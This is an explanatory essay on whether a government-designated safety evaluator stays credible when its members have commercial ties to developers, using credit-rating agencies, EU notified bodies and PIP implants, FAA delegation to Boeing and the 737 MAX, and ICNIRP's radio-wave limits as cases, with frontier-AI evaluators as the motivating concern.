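# Can a single designated expert body be a credible evaluator when its members have commercial ties to developers?

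## What is a designated evaluator, and what counts as a commercial tie?

A designated evaluator is a body whose safety findings a government has chosen to rely on, by law, contract, licence or formal recognition. The US National Academies largely fill this role for Congress, and in 2011 their medical arm, the Institute of Medicine, published a study on managing chronic pain. Three years later, according to BioEdge, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and MedPage Today found that nine of the panel's 19 experts had current or recent connections to companies that make narcotic painkillers. William Kearney, a spokesman for the Academies, said they stood by the reports in question.

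Both statements can be true, because the journalists had described who sat on the panel and Kearney defended what the panel wrote. How far a panel's membership should affect trust in what it writes is an old question in medicine and chemicals regulation. It now arises for the organisations that test frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### Four jobs

Evaluators do four different jobs, and many bodies do more than one. With lead in children's toys, for example, finding the hazard means establishing that lead can harm a child's developing brain. Estimating the risk means working out how much lead children swallow from toys and how much damage that dose does. Setting a limit means choosing the concentration above which no toy may be sold, which involves a view about tolerable harm as well as science. The radiation-protection commission ICNIRP sets limits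 for radio waves. Checking against a standard means testing a batch of toys and reporting whether it falls under the limit.

The jobs leave very different amounts of room for judgement. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) that the more closely a method follows conventional practice, the less room there is for improper influence. A technician who runs a prescribed test on a prescribed sample has little latitude. A panel that decides which animal studies count as evidence of a hazard has a great deal, and its omissions affect the later jobs, because nobody sets a limit for a hazard that no one has recorded. The same shareholding is therefore more serious for a member of a hazard panel than for a technician.

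### Conflict of interest

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. It defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". An Institute of Medicine committee built on this in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such undue influence. "Risk" is the clearer word, since a reader could take "tends" to mean that judgement is usually unduly influenced.

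An evaluator's primary interest is a correct account of the hazard or the risk. The secondary interest is whatever the evaluator stands to gain or lose with the developer, the company that makes or sells the technology. The committee also counted ambition, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. Rules concentrate on money because people can count and compare it, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

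Both definitions apply regardless of what the person goes on to do. A panellist who owns shares in a paint company has a conflict from the day she takes her seat, even if every vote she casts is impeccable. The committee argued that if the shares do distort her judgement, the offence becomes something like malpractice or scientific misconduct, which calls for quite different procedures.

People who are told they have a conflict still often take offence. Some ask critics to look at their reputation and actual conduct. Thompson replies that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, that a serious attempt would invade many people's privacy, and that decision makers do not always know their own motives. Others ask critics to judge the decision, not their finances. But most people who depend on a decision cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This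 second reply applies especially to designated evaluators, because a government that could check every finding itself would hardly need one. The Academies' own policy, quoted in Pielke (2010), *NAS on COI*, described conflict rules as "objective and prophylactic" and disclaimed any assessment of a person's behaviour or character.

A commercial tie is not an accusation, and it does not prove that a particular finding is wrong. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, studied how the Academies choose their committees because it believed that a committee's make-up strongly influences its conclusions. It did not evaluate individual reports or dispute the high marks that scientists give them.

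### Bias and capture

Bias is a systematic lean in judgement towards one conclusion, whatever its cause. A toxicologist who has defended a theory for thirty years may be heavily biased without owning any shares, and a paid consultant may not be biased at all. The policy that Pielke quoted defines a conflict of interest as an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. In their rules for committees, the National Academies ask separately for an appropriate balance of members and for members who are free of conflicts. Balance can reduce bias because members with opposite leanings may correct each other, but two shareholders in the same company will not correct each other's conflict.

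Capture is a lasting state in which a public-interest body serves those it exists to check. It concerns the conduct of an institution over time, so a list of its members' shareholdings cannot establish it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and journalists diagnose capture much too readily, and they proposed a demanding test. Whoever alleges it should:

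- give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, to the railroad president Charles Perkins. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads. He predicted that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss pointed out that it proves only that one interested observer expected this.

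They also distinguished degrees of capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a new policy and agency. The requirement of intent is the most debatable part of their scheme, and they accepted that it may cause observers to miss real cases. A committee could come to think like the developers simply because its members trained alongside the developers' staff. This would not count as capture under their test, even though the public would be no better served than if it did. In ProMarket, Carpenter acknowledged that society has not agreed on the measurements or warning signs that would identify capture, and suggested the statutes Congress has passed as one way to define the public interest.

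### Kinds of commercial tie

A commercial tie is any link to a developer through which an evaluator or its members gain or lose money. To judge how likely a tie is to sway someone, Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee considered its value relative to normal earnings in that person's profession, its duration and closeness, and how much discretion the person has. The table applies these criteria to eight kinds of tie, ordered from typically strongest to weakest.

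| Tie | How it works | What makes it heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The developer pays a salary and can stop it | Seniority, or pay in shares |
| Shares and options | The holder's wealth moves with the company's value | A small company with one main product |
| Consultancy | The developer pays fees to the expert personally | A contract of several years, or a seat on an advisory board |
| Research grants | The developer funds the work, often through a university | Sponsor control over data or publication |
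| Other business | The evaluator sells the developer something besides the evaluation | A large share of the evaluator's income |
| Expected future jobs | No money moves yet, but an offer may come | Few other employers in the field |
| Free access or computing | The developer supplies what the evaluator would otherwise have to buy or do without | No alternative supplier |
| Donors who hold the developer's shares | A donor's means rise and fall with the company | Reliance on one donor |

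Some cases will not follow this order. A large consultancy is a more serious tie than a few shares in a conglomerate, whereas a stake in a small biotechnology firm can multiply in value or become worthless on the result of one clinical trial. The committee ranked a research contract below a consultancy mainly because a university can review the contract for data access and publication rights, while a consultant may report the arrangement only in general terms. It gave the example of an expert who declares payments "over $20,000" when the true sum is $200,000.

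The ties in the lower rows deserve more attention than their cash value suggests. The committee reads social science research as indicating that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that the recipient may be unaware of it. A declaration of current income doesn't reveal hopes of a future job. Carpenter and Moss describe a commissioner at a telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They call capture plausible in such a case but warn that this is far from proof. Free access doesn't enrich anyone personally, but an evaluator who can't work without it has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. This position is familiar to AI evaluators. A donor's shares in a developer are a more remote tie still, because the donor may not care what the evaluator finds. They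 matter most when a fall in the developer's value would shrink the evaluator's budget.

### The member's tie and the body's own

According to *Declaration of interests*, the World Health Organization's guidance on the subject, conflicts of interest can be organisational or personal, and one body can have both. A member who owns shares in a developer can withdraw from a decision (recusal) and leave it to colleagues who own none. Recusal doesn't help when the body itself depends on a developer's fees, because that conflict affects every member. Thompson warned in 2009 that the risk from institutional conflicts had grown faster than the procedures for dealing with it.

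Money paid to an individual can also pass to an institution. The Institute of Medicine committee worried less about payments to an institution than about payments that raise an individual's income. But when a consultant gives her fees to her laboratory, the laboratory and colleagues who never signed a contract also gain an interest in keeping the client. The committee noted that a company's sponsorship of one project can cast doubt on the work of other researchers in the same place.

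Members' ties also reflect on the body because the body picks the members. In *National Biotechnology Panel Faces New Conflict of Interest Questions*, Strom described critics who objected to biotechnology links on a later Academies panel and questioned how the Academies had selected it. The Academies later revised their conflict policy. In *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, Taylor linked the revision to revelations that committee members had not disclosed relationships with industry.

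### Two parts of credibility

An evaluator is credible when its findings are accurate and people believe them for good reason. People have good reason if, without redoing the work themselves, they have evidence that the findings are likely to be accurate.

Research on scientific advice has mostly studied whether people believe it. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that advice influences decisions only when it is sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Salient advice is relevant to the decision maker's choice. Credible advice, in their narrower sense, is advice that the audience perceives as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimate advice comes from a process that the audience perceives as unbiased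 and fair. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought the three attributes to a wider scientific readership. They seem to matter inside expert committees as well. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, a study of malaria policy at the World Health Organization, found that technically good evidence failed to secure universal agreement and that the experts also cared about relevance and fair process.

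Few users can assess the science directly, so most judge it "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it. They look at who took part, which organisations backed the work and whether those organisations have been right before. They also discount a result if they think interests decided it, so a commercial tie can damage an evaluator's credibility even when the science is sound. Users can also trust weak work because a famous name is behind it. A survey showing that the public trusts an evaluator therefore does not establish that the trust is deserved.

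An evaluator can be accurate without giving outsiders good reason to believe it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two laboratories test the same toys for lead. The toy maker owns the first. Its staff measure the lead correctly and report that the toys pass, but they keep the data private, so parents cannot tell this honest report from the one they might have received had the toys failed. The second laboratory takes no money from the industry, publishes its methods and raw readings, and has a long record of being right, but this time a hidden instrument fault doubles every reading. Parents have good reason to believe its result, even though it is wrong. They are still better off with the second laboratory in the long run, because anyone can check the published readings and may find the fault.

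Independence divides in the same way. An evaluator is independent in fact when its ties do not distort its judgement. It is independent in appearance when a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts would have no reason to suspect that they do. Accuracy requires only independence in fact, but whether outsiders have good reason to believe the evaluator depends largely on independence in appearance, because that is what they can examine.

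Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the appearance of a conflict. World Health Organization guidelines require expert advisers to disclose any potential or "reasonably perceived" conflict. *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), guidance from the international standards body ISO, goes further and distinguishes actual, apparent and potential conflicts. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee rejected that kind of division. They argued that it suggests no real conflict exists until someone has given in to it, and that it lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge. They have the better argument about conflicts. A conflict is a set of circumstances that outsiders can see, so an "apparent" one is either a conflict or a misunderstanding. Appearance is still a fair test of independence, as long as the observer is reasonable and has the facts.

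However, avoiding every appearance of a conflict can make a panel's work less useful. According to IAP, a network of the world's science academies, the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and those positions may give them insight the panel badly needs. Thompson describes a scientist who discovered a promising treatment and holds the patent on it. Letting her help design the clinical trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results. Cash and colleagues found that, in the cases they studied, separating scientists from interested parties protected the credibility of their advice but often made it less relevant to the people who had to act on it.

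## How do governments choose an authoritative evaluator, and why do they often settle on one?

A government that relies on someone else's safety findings has to decide whose findings count. It may set up its own agency, appoint a committee of experts, recognise a private body that others already rely on, license a class of bodies, or let the developer's employees do the checking under official supervision. The table shows the usual arrangement for each option, though individual countries differ.

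| Route | Who decides | Usual criteria | Legal effect | How the status ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | The legislature, by statute | A public mandate, with specialists whom the agency hires itself | The agency's approval is the legal permission | A new statute moves or abolishes its powers |
| Appointed expert committee | A minister, an agency, or an academy acting at the government's request | Members' expertise, a balance of views, freedom from conflicts | Usually none, since officials may ignore the advice | The committee reports and disbands, or the appointing body replaces its members |
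| Recognition of a private body | A regulator or legislature whose rules refer to the body's findings | Reputation and existing use | A finding has consequences under those rules | The regulator withdraws recognition or rewrites the rules |
| Licensing of a class of bodies | A public authority admits each body, and the developer picks one | Published requirements on staff, independence and insurance | A certificate from any licensed body lets the product onto the market | The authority withdraws the licence |
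| Delegation to the developer's staff | The agency authorises the company or its individual employees | Technical qualifications and the company's experience | The employees' findings count towards the agency's approval | The agency takes the work back |

Many fields mix these routes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a state agency that certifies aircraft, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. ICNIRP has influence because governments adopt its limits on exposure to radio waves. Some US state legislation on AI evaluators follows the licensing model.

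An evaluator can have more influence than its formal powers suggest. An expert committee's report isn't binding, but a minister who rejects it has to explain why and rarely has a second committee to cite. A credit-rating agency can't forbid anyone to buy a bond, but if a fund is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, the agency's ratings determine what the fund can buy.

The routes also differ in who picks the evaluator for a particular product. When a government licenses a class of bodies, it decides only which ones are eligible, and the developer chooses among them and normally pays for the work. An agency that delegates may even let the developer choose the individuals who will act for the agency. A body with official status can therefore still depend on the goodwill of the companies it checks to get each job.

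### Why governments settle on one body

Few people can judge whether a flight-control system is safe or whether an animal study reveals a hazard, and most of them already have jobs. A single body can bring them together, whereas rival bodies would compete to hire them. This scarcity also explains why its members so often have commercial ties, since developers want the same people.

A single body also produces uniform limits, so manufacturers know in advance what will satisfy the law. If two bodies set different limits for lead in toys, a manufacturer would have to find out which one a court would apply.

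Authorities can also avoid the cost of choosing evaluators themselves by adopting a designation that already exists. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, relied on a short list of credit-rating agencies, private firms that give opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Other authorities soon used the same list. According to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), the US Department of Education used these agencies' ratings to set financial standards for institutions in its student aid programmes, and California used them to restrict insurers' investments. In El Salvador, an agency could register under securities law if the SEC had recognised it.

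The drawback of designating one body is that nobody of equal standing can contradict it when it is wrong. Outside critics can publish their own assessment, but the rules do not refer to it, and the critics may not see the same evidence. For example, an exemption let American companies give rating agencies confidential information that they withheld from investors. A research director at the fund manager Fidelity told the SEC that this caused her firm great concern. Ford's treasurer replied that ratings would get worse without the exemption, because Ford would never publish its future product plans. Privileged access improves an evaluator's findings but also makes them harder for anyone else to check.

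A body that many rules mention also becomes difficult to drop. In 1992 the SEC considered removing credit ratings from its rules, keeping the existing system, or supervising the rating agencies more closely. The commissioners could not agree, so the system stayed. When the SEC asked for public comments in 1994, most of the 25 replies supported keeping the recognised agencies, partly because the rules on brokers' capital had come to depend on their ratings. The SEC proposed a formal definition in 1997 and had still not acted on it in 2003. By then Congress had written the agencies into statutes on banking, housing, education and transport. A regulator that lost confidence in them would have had to find a substitute for each of those uses.

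### Credit-rating agencies in the United States

American brokers have to keep capital against losses on the securities they own. In 1975 the SEC let them hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had graded as investment quality, because such bonds were usually easier to sell and steadier in price. The SEC did not define the phrase. After consulting the commissioners, its staff decided that Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch qualified because their ratings were in national use. Any other agency had to ask for a "no-action letter", in which the staff promised not to recommend enforcement against brokers who relied on its ratings.

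The letters gradually revealed that the SEC staff cared most about whether the main users of ratings across the country considered an agency credible and reliable. The staff also looked at its finances, personnel, procedures and independence from the companies it rated. But no SEC rule contained these criteria, and applicants complained that they could not tell how much evidence would be enough. The Congressional Research Service (2024) described the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC also did not regularly supervise the agencies it had recognised, and in 1994 it acknowledged that it had no formal mechanism for monitoring them.

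The emphasis on a national reputation made it hard for newcomers to enter. An agency needed a national following to win recognition, but investors had less reason to buy its ratings until it was recognised. The US Department of Justice told the SEC in 1998 that the requirement probably created a "nearly insurmountable barrier" to new entrants. The president of one small agency testified that his company stopped growing when another firm was recognised. The president of Egan-Jones, another small agency, thought a firm could survive without recognition, and the established agencies said recognition made little difference to their business.

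The history of SEC recognition supports the critics but is not conclusive. The SEC recognised four more agencies between 1982 and 1991, but mergers absorbed all four. In January 2003 only the original three were still recognised, out of an estimated 130 to 150 rating agencies worldwide. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) counted nine firms that had ever held the status, five of which still held it in April 2005. However, the SEC thought that investors might not want ratings from more than two or three agencies, so the market might have stayed concentrated even without SEC recognition.

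The agencies originally made their money by selling subscriptions to investors. By the mid-1970s, around the time of the first designations, the largest had begun to charge the issuers, the companies and institutions that sell the bonds, partly because they found it hard to keep their ratings from non-subscribers. By 2002 issuers supplied about 90 per cent of revenue at Fitch and in Moody's ratings business. The fees generally rose with the size of the bond issue. The agencies also sold issuers advice on how a planned merger or share buyback would affect their ratings. Critics compared this to an accounting firm selling consultancy to the companies it audits.

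The large rating agencies accepted that they had a potential conflict of interest and argued that they managed it well. Standard & Poor's said that no single issuer supplied more than about 2 per cent of its ratings revenue. The agencies did not tie analysts' pay to the fees that particular issuers paid. They also argued that selling good ratings would destroy the reputation an agency's income depended on.

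The energy company Enron's collapse gave this defence some support. The agencies rated Enron a good credit risk until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. Senate committee staff who investigated concluded that Moody's had kept the rating at investment grade that November because of new information from financial institutions and others, not because of improper pressure. They did find that analysts had lacked diligence, accepting the word of Enron's officials and failing to probe obscure passages in its accounts. Poor supervision explains this failure better than payment does, because the agencies had little to fear from doing careless work.

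The defence was harder to sustain for mortgage securities, which are bonds that pay investors out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. Under a 1984 statute, a bond met the legal definition of a "mortgage related security" only if at least one recognised agency rated it in one of its two highest categories. A seller who wanted that status needed a high rating, but from only one agency. The 2 per cent limit was also less reassuring than it sounded. The SEC had noted in 2003 that a few large firms underwrote a large share of bond offerings, so an agency that displeased one underwriter risked losing the business of many issuers.

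Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* describes critics who blame the overly favourable ratings before the 2008 crisis on the agencies being paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. Payment cannot be the whole explanation, because issuers had been paying for three decades. The agencies could also argue that most banks and investors misjudged house prices as they did. Still, issuer payment gave every large agency a reason to make the same kind of mistake. The agencies' official designation then spread the damage, because regulated investors had to use their ratings and could not easily replace them with a more sceptical opinion.

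Congress had already begun to change the system with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which replaced no-action letters with registration and oversight. The SEC implemented the act through rules in June 2007, and its release *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (2007) acknowledged that critics had found the letters lacking in transparency. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*, a new applicant had to produce certificates from large institutional investors who had used its ratings for at least three years, with at least two certificates for each category of borrower. Agencies that already had a no-action letter did not need any certificates. The law therefore gave newcomers a clear procedure but still required them to build a following first.

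The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further and required federal regulators to remove reliance on ratings from their own rules, which reduced the designation's legal force. As Private Banker International reported, it also required the SEC to examine every registered agency at least once a year and publish the main findings. Kane (2020), in a speech for the SEC, described the separate office that has handled this work since 2012 and the statistics that agencies must publish on how often their rated borrowers default. Outsiders can use these statistics to compare an agency's past ratings with actual defaults.

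The reforms have improved supervision far more than they have changed the market. In March 2024 there were ten registered agencies, but the original three took 91 per cent of the revenue. Issuers typically still pay for ratings, and they still choose the agency, although the SEC reported to Congress in December 2012 on assigned ratings, under which someone else would choose. In one annual review, SEC staff found that one or more agencies did not do enough to keep business and market-share considerations out of the development of new rating methods.

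### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

The European Union uses licensing for medical devices. Each member state designates "notified bodies" to check devices before sale. Directive 93/42, the EU medical device law that applied in the PIP affair, explicitly required these bodies to be independent, employ scientific staff able to assess the devices, and carry liability insurance. A manufacturer could apply to any suitable notified body. If the body approved a high-risk device's design and the manufacturer's quality system, the manufacturer could attach the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU.

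Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

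Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the silicone. The lower German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought that regular announced visits were sufficient as long as nothing aroused suspicion, and that certification was not meant to protect patients. However, the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it.

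Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided three points:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although it had the power to do all three.
- If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations, which included deciding whether the certificate could stand.
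- The purpose of the body's work was to protect patients, but national law would decide whether patients could claim damages when it failed.

The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, the highest civil court set that reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Courts in the two countries applied the same directive to the same inspections and reached opposite results.

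TÜV Rheinland's legal defence was strong. Under the directive, a notified body "may" visit unannounced, and the EU court agreed that such bodies needed an appropriate degree of discretion. The company's task was to audit a quality system, and PIP was accused of deceiving it. However, a patient who saw the CE mark would probably have assumed that someone had checked what was in the implants. The duty to act on evidence gives her only a little protection, because a body that never checks the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence.

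The weak inspection duties explain more of this failure than the designation criteria or the payment. The criteria were published and sensible, and the court records do not show that TÜV Rheinland ignored a known fault to keep a client. But the developer's freedom to choose its notified body probably made the weak duties weaker in practice. A notified body that fully used its optional powers would have been slower, more expensive and less welcome than a competitor that did not. The EU's new regulation on medical devices, adopted in April 2017, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

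### The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has let private individuals do certification work for more than 50 years because an airliner is too complex for the agency's staff to check in full, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of how delegation worked at Boeing.

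The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act on its behalf, some of them company employees and others independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency who oversaw the work. In November 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect four years later. The agency now authorised whole companies, and experienced ones like Boeing appointed and managed the employees who acted for the agency. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work. According to a review the FAA commissioned from several aviation authorities, the office that supervised them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers.

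The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and to review new or safety-critical designs itself. It broadly followed this approach at first on the 737 MAX, delegating 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature, software called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

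Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA's specialists did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, not as a new function. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The international reviewers concluded that the FAA could not independently judge how well Boeing had done this work. They also found that Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for representatives to raise concerns with the agency. The committee staff believed, reasonably though in hindsight, that FAA engineers who knew the full details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls.

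The representatives drew their salaries from Boeing, which is the strongest kind of commercial tie, and there is evidence that they felt pressure because of it. In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The managers in charge of the MAX programme knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

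However, Boeing had also paid many of the engineers who served under the older system. After 2005, the rules changed on who appointed them and whom they could talk to. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared. The comparison suggests that losing direct supervision made a long-standing conflict of interest dangerous. It does not prove this, because commercial pressure and false assumptions about how quickly pilots would react also contributed to the 737 MAX's problems.

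Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The FAA also pointed to its record. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and suffered one passenger death. Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work during that period, so the record is a serious argument against the view that delegation must fail. The committee staff answered that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. They also thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

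The FAA had warnings before it certified the MAX in March 2017. In 2015 it settled a series of enforcement cases against Boeing for an initial $12 million. It had found that Boeing employees meant to represent the agency were representing the company, and it made Boeing agree that the two most senior of them would not advocate for Boeing. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They argued that it was contrary to human nature to expect a company always to reach the right finding despite a large financial incentive.

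The FAA, the state agency at the top of this arrangement, was also susceptible to pressure. On two safety questions, one of them about the MAX's rudder cables, senior FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, though, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The committee staff called the overall result regulatory capture. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the staff would also need to show that Boeing deliberately and effectively moved the FAA away from the public interest. The decisions to overrule experts are evidence of such a shift, but understaffing and misplaced confidence could explain much of the rest.

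On 30 September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered a bipartisan bill that responded to these findings, according to its *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen* (2020). That December Congress passed a reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each new representative an aircraft manufacturer selects, and it prohibits the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work. The Act left delegation in place, and Boeing's representatives are still its employees.

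## What does the dispute over mobile-phone radiation limits show?

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) is a private scientific association in Germany. It recommends limits on exposure to radio waves, visible and ultraviolet light, and other radiation that lacks the energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Many governments base their rules for mobile phones and phone masts on these limits. The rating agencies, TÜV Rheinland and Boeing's representatives were all paid by the companies they checked, whereas ICNIRP says it accepts no money from industry, and its members are volunteers. Critics have still for years accused it of conflicts of interest. They also object to how it chooses members, how many other official panels those members sit on, and whose research it cites.

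### How ICNIRP works

The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), which brings together societies of radiation-protection specialists, approved ICNIRP's charter in 1992. Under the *Statutes of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2025), ICNIRP has a chair, a vice-chair and between five and twelve other members. The twelve current members, listed in ICNIRP's *Commission*, have worked mainly in universities, hospitals and public agencies.

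ICNIRP's sitting members elect new members every four years, by secret ballot and simple majority. Members, IRPA and IRPA's associated societies can nominate candidates, and the Commission can invite other radiation-protection bodies to do so. Under ICNIRP's 2023 *Commission Election* notice, people could nominate themselves only if a listed society endorsed them. The statutes give no outside body a vote or a veto.

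Seven of the Commission's twelve members joined in July 2024, and members should normally serve no more than three terms. But three of those seven had already worked in ICNIRP's Scientific Expert Group, a larger pool of specialists who help to draft its documents. People also move from the Commission to the group. ICNIRP's *Scientific Expert Group* page lists Rodney Croft, who chaired the Commission until 2024.

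ICNIRP (2022) set out its rules on independence, partly to correct what it called misinformation about its conduct. It does not admit anyone who works for industry or for another organisation that could profit from its advice. It normally excludes paid consultants to such organisations too, but makes exceptions when the fee is very small or unrelated to the work, and publishes its reasons. Members update their declarations of interest every year, and ICNIRP publishes them online with its own assessment. Its funding comes from governments and non-profit scientific bodies, including the German environment ministry, IRPA, the Australian radiation-protection agency and New Zealand's health ministry.

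The Commission decides by simple majority whether a member's interests compromise its independence. The 2023 statutes mentioned only employment in this context. The 2025 version closed an obvious gap by adding "any other interest", but the member's own colleagues still make the decision.

ICNIRP says that the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization and the European Union formally recognise it as a consultative body. ICNIRP's *Meeting on the International Systems of Ionizing and Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023), a joint note that followed a meeting with the WHO and the International Labour Organization that year, named it as the developer of the protection system for non-ionizing radiation. Its limits have no legal force until a public authority adopts them. In 1999 the Council of the European Union issued a non-binding recommendation of limits for the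 public based on ICNIRP's, and EU directives now cover workers. ICNIRP's members sometimes help authorities with this step. Nigel Cridland led the team that wrote the European Commission's practical guide to its directive on electromagnetic fields, and Ken Karipidis, ICNIRP's vice-chair, has sat on the working groups that develop Australia's exposure standards.

### The scientific disagreement

Radio waves heat the body, and enough heating is harmful. Specialists measure the dose as the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. In its 2020 guidelines, ICNIRP concluded that research had not substantiated any harm below a whole-body average of about 4 watts per kilogram. It set the limit for the public at one-fiftieth of that level, 0.08 watts per kilogram.

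Both sides accept that heating can injure people. They disagree about whether long exposure to weaker radio waves can cause cancer, infertility or other harm by some means other than heat. If it can, the fifty-fold margin is less reassuring, because ICNIRP calculated it from the harm that heating causes.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as evidence. ICNIRP acts only on "substantiated" effects. An effect generally qualifies only if researchers have observed it in more than one study, measured the dose properly and compared exposed subjects with a sham-exposed group, and if the result makes sense alongside other research. Nordhagen and Flydal (2022), in *Self-referencing authorships behind the ICNIRP 2020 radiation protection guidelines*, object that these criteria suit physics better than biology. As they read the criteria, ICNIRP expects harm to rise steadily with the dose and wants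 a physical mechanism to explain it. They argue that inconsistent results are normal in living systems and can still be good evidence.

The US National Toxicology Program spent $30 million exposing rodents to phone radiation and concluded there was "clear evidence" of cancer in rats. ICNIRP found the results unconvincing and did not think they justified precautions. According to Microwave News' *New Challenge to ICNIRP*, Ronald Melnick, the toxicologist who designed the experiment, later took the lead in writing a paper against the existing limits for the International Commission on the Biological Effects of EMFs (ICBE-EMF), a rival group of scientists and activists. The journal publishing the paper offered ICNIRP space to reply in the same issue if it delivered a manuscript within 30 days, and ICNIRP declined.

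Requiring replication protects the public from false alarms, which are likely when many small laboratories each test many possible effects. It is harder to defend requiring a known mechanism, since doctors have often recognised a hazard before anyone could explain it. Even independent experts could reasonably disagree about how much evidence should trigger precautions, because the answer depends partly on values.

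### What members declare

Members report their interests on a standard form, ICNIRP's *Declaration of Personal Interests*. In May 2025 Frank de Vocht, an epidemiologist at the University of Bristol who had joined the Commission the year before, declared two current ties to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation funded largely by electricity companies. EPRI pays him for occasional advice, and these payments make up 3 per cent of his personal income. It also funds a project at his university on people who live near power lines.

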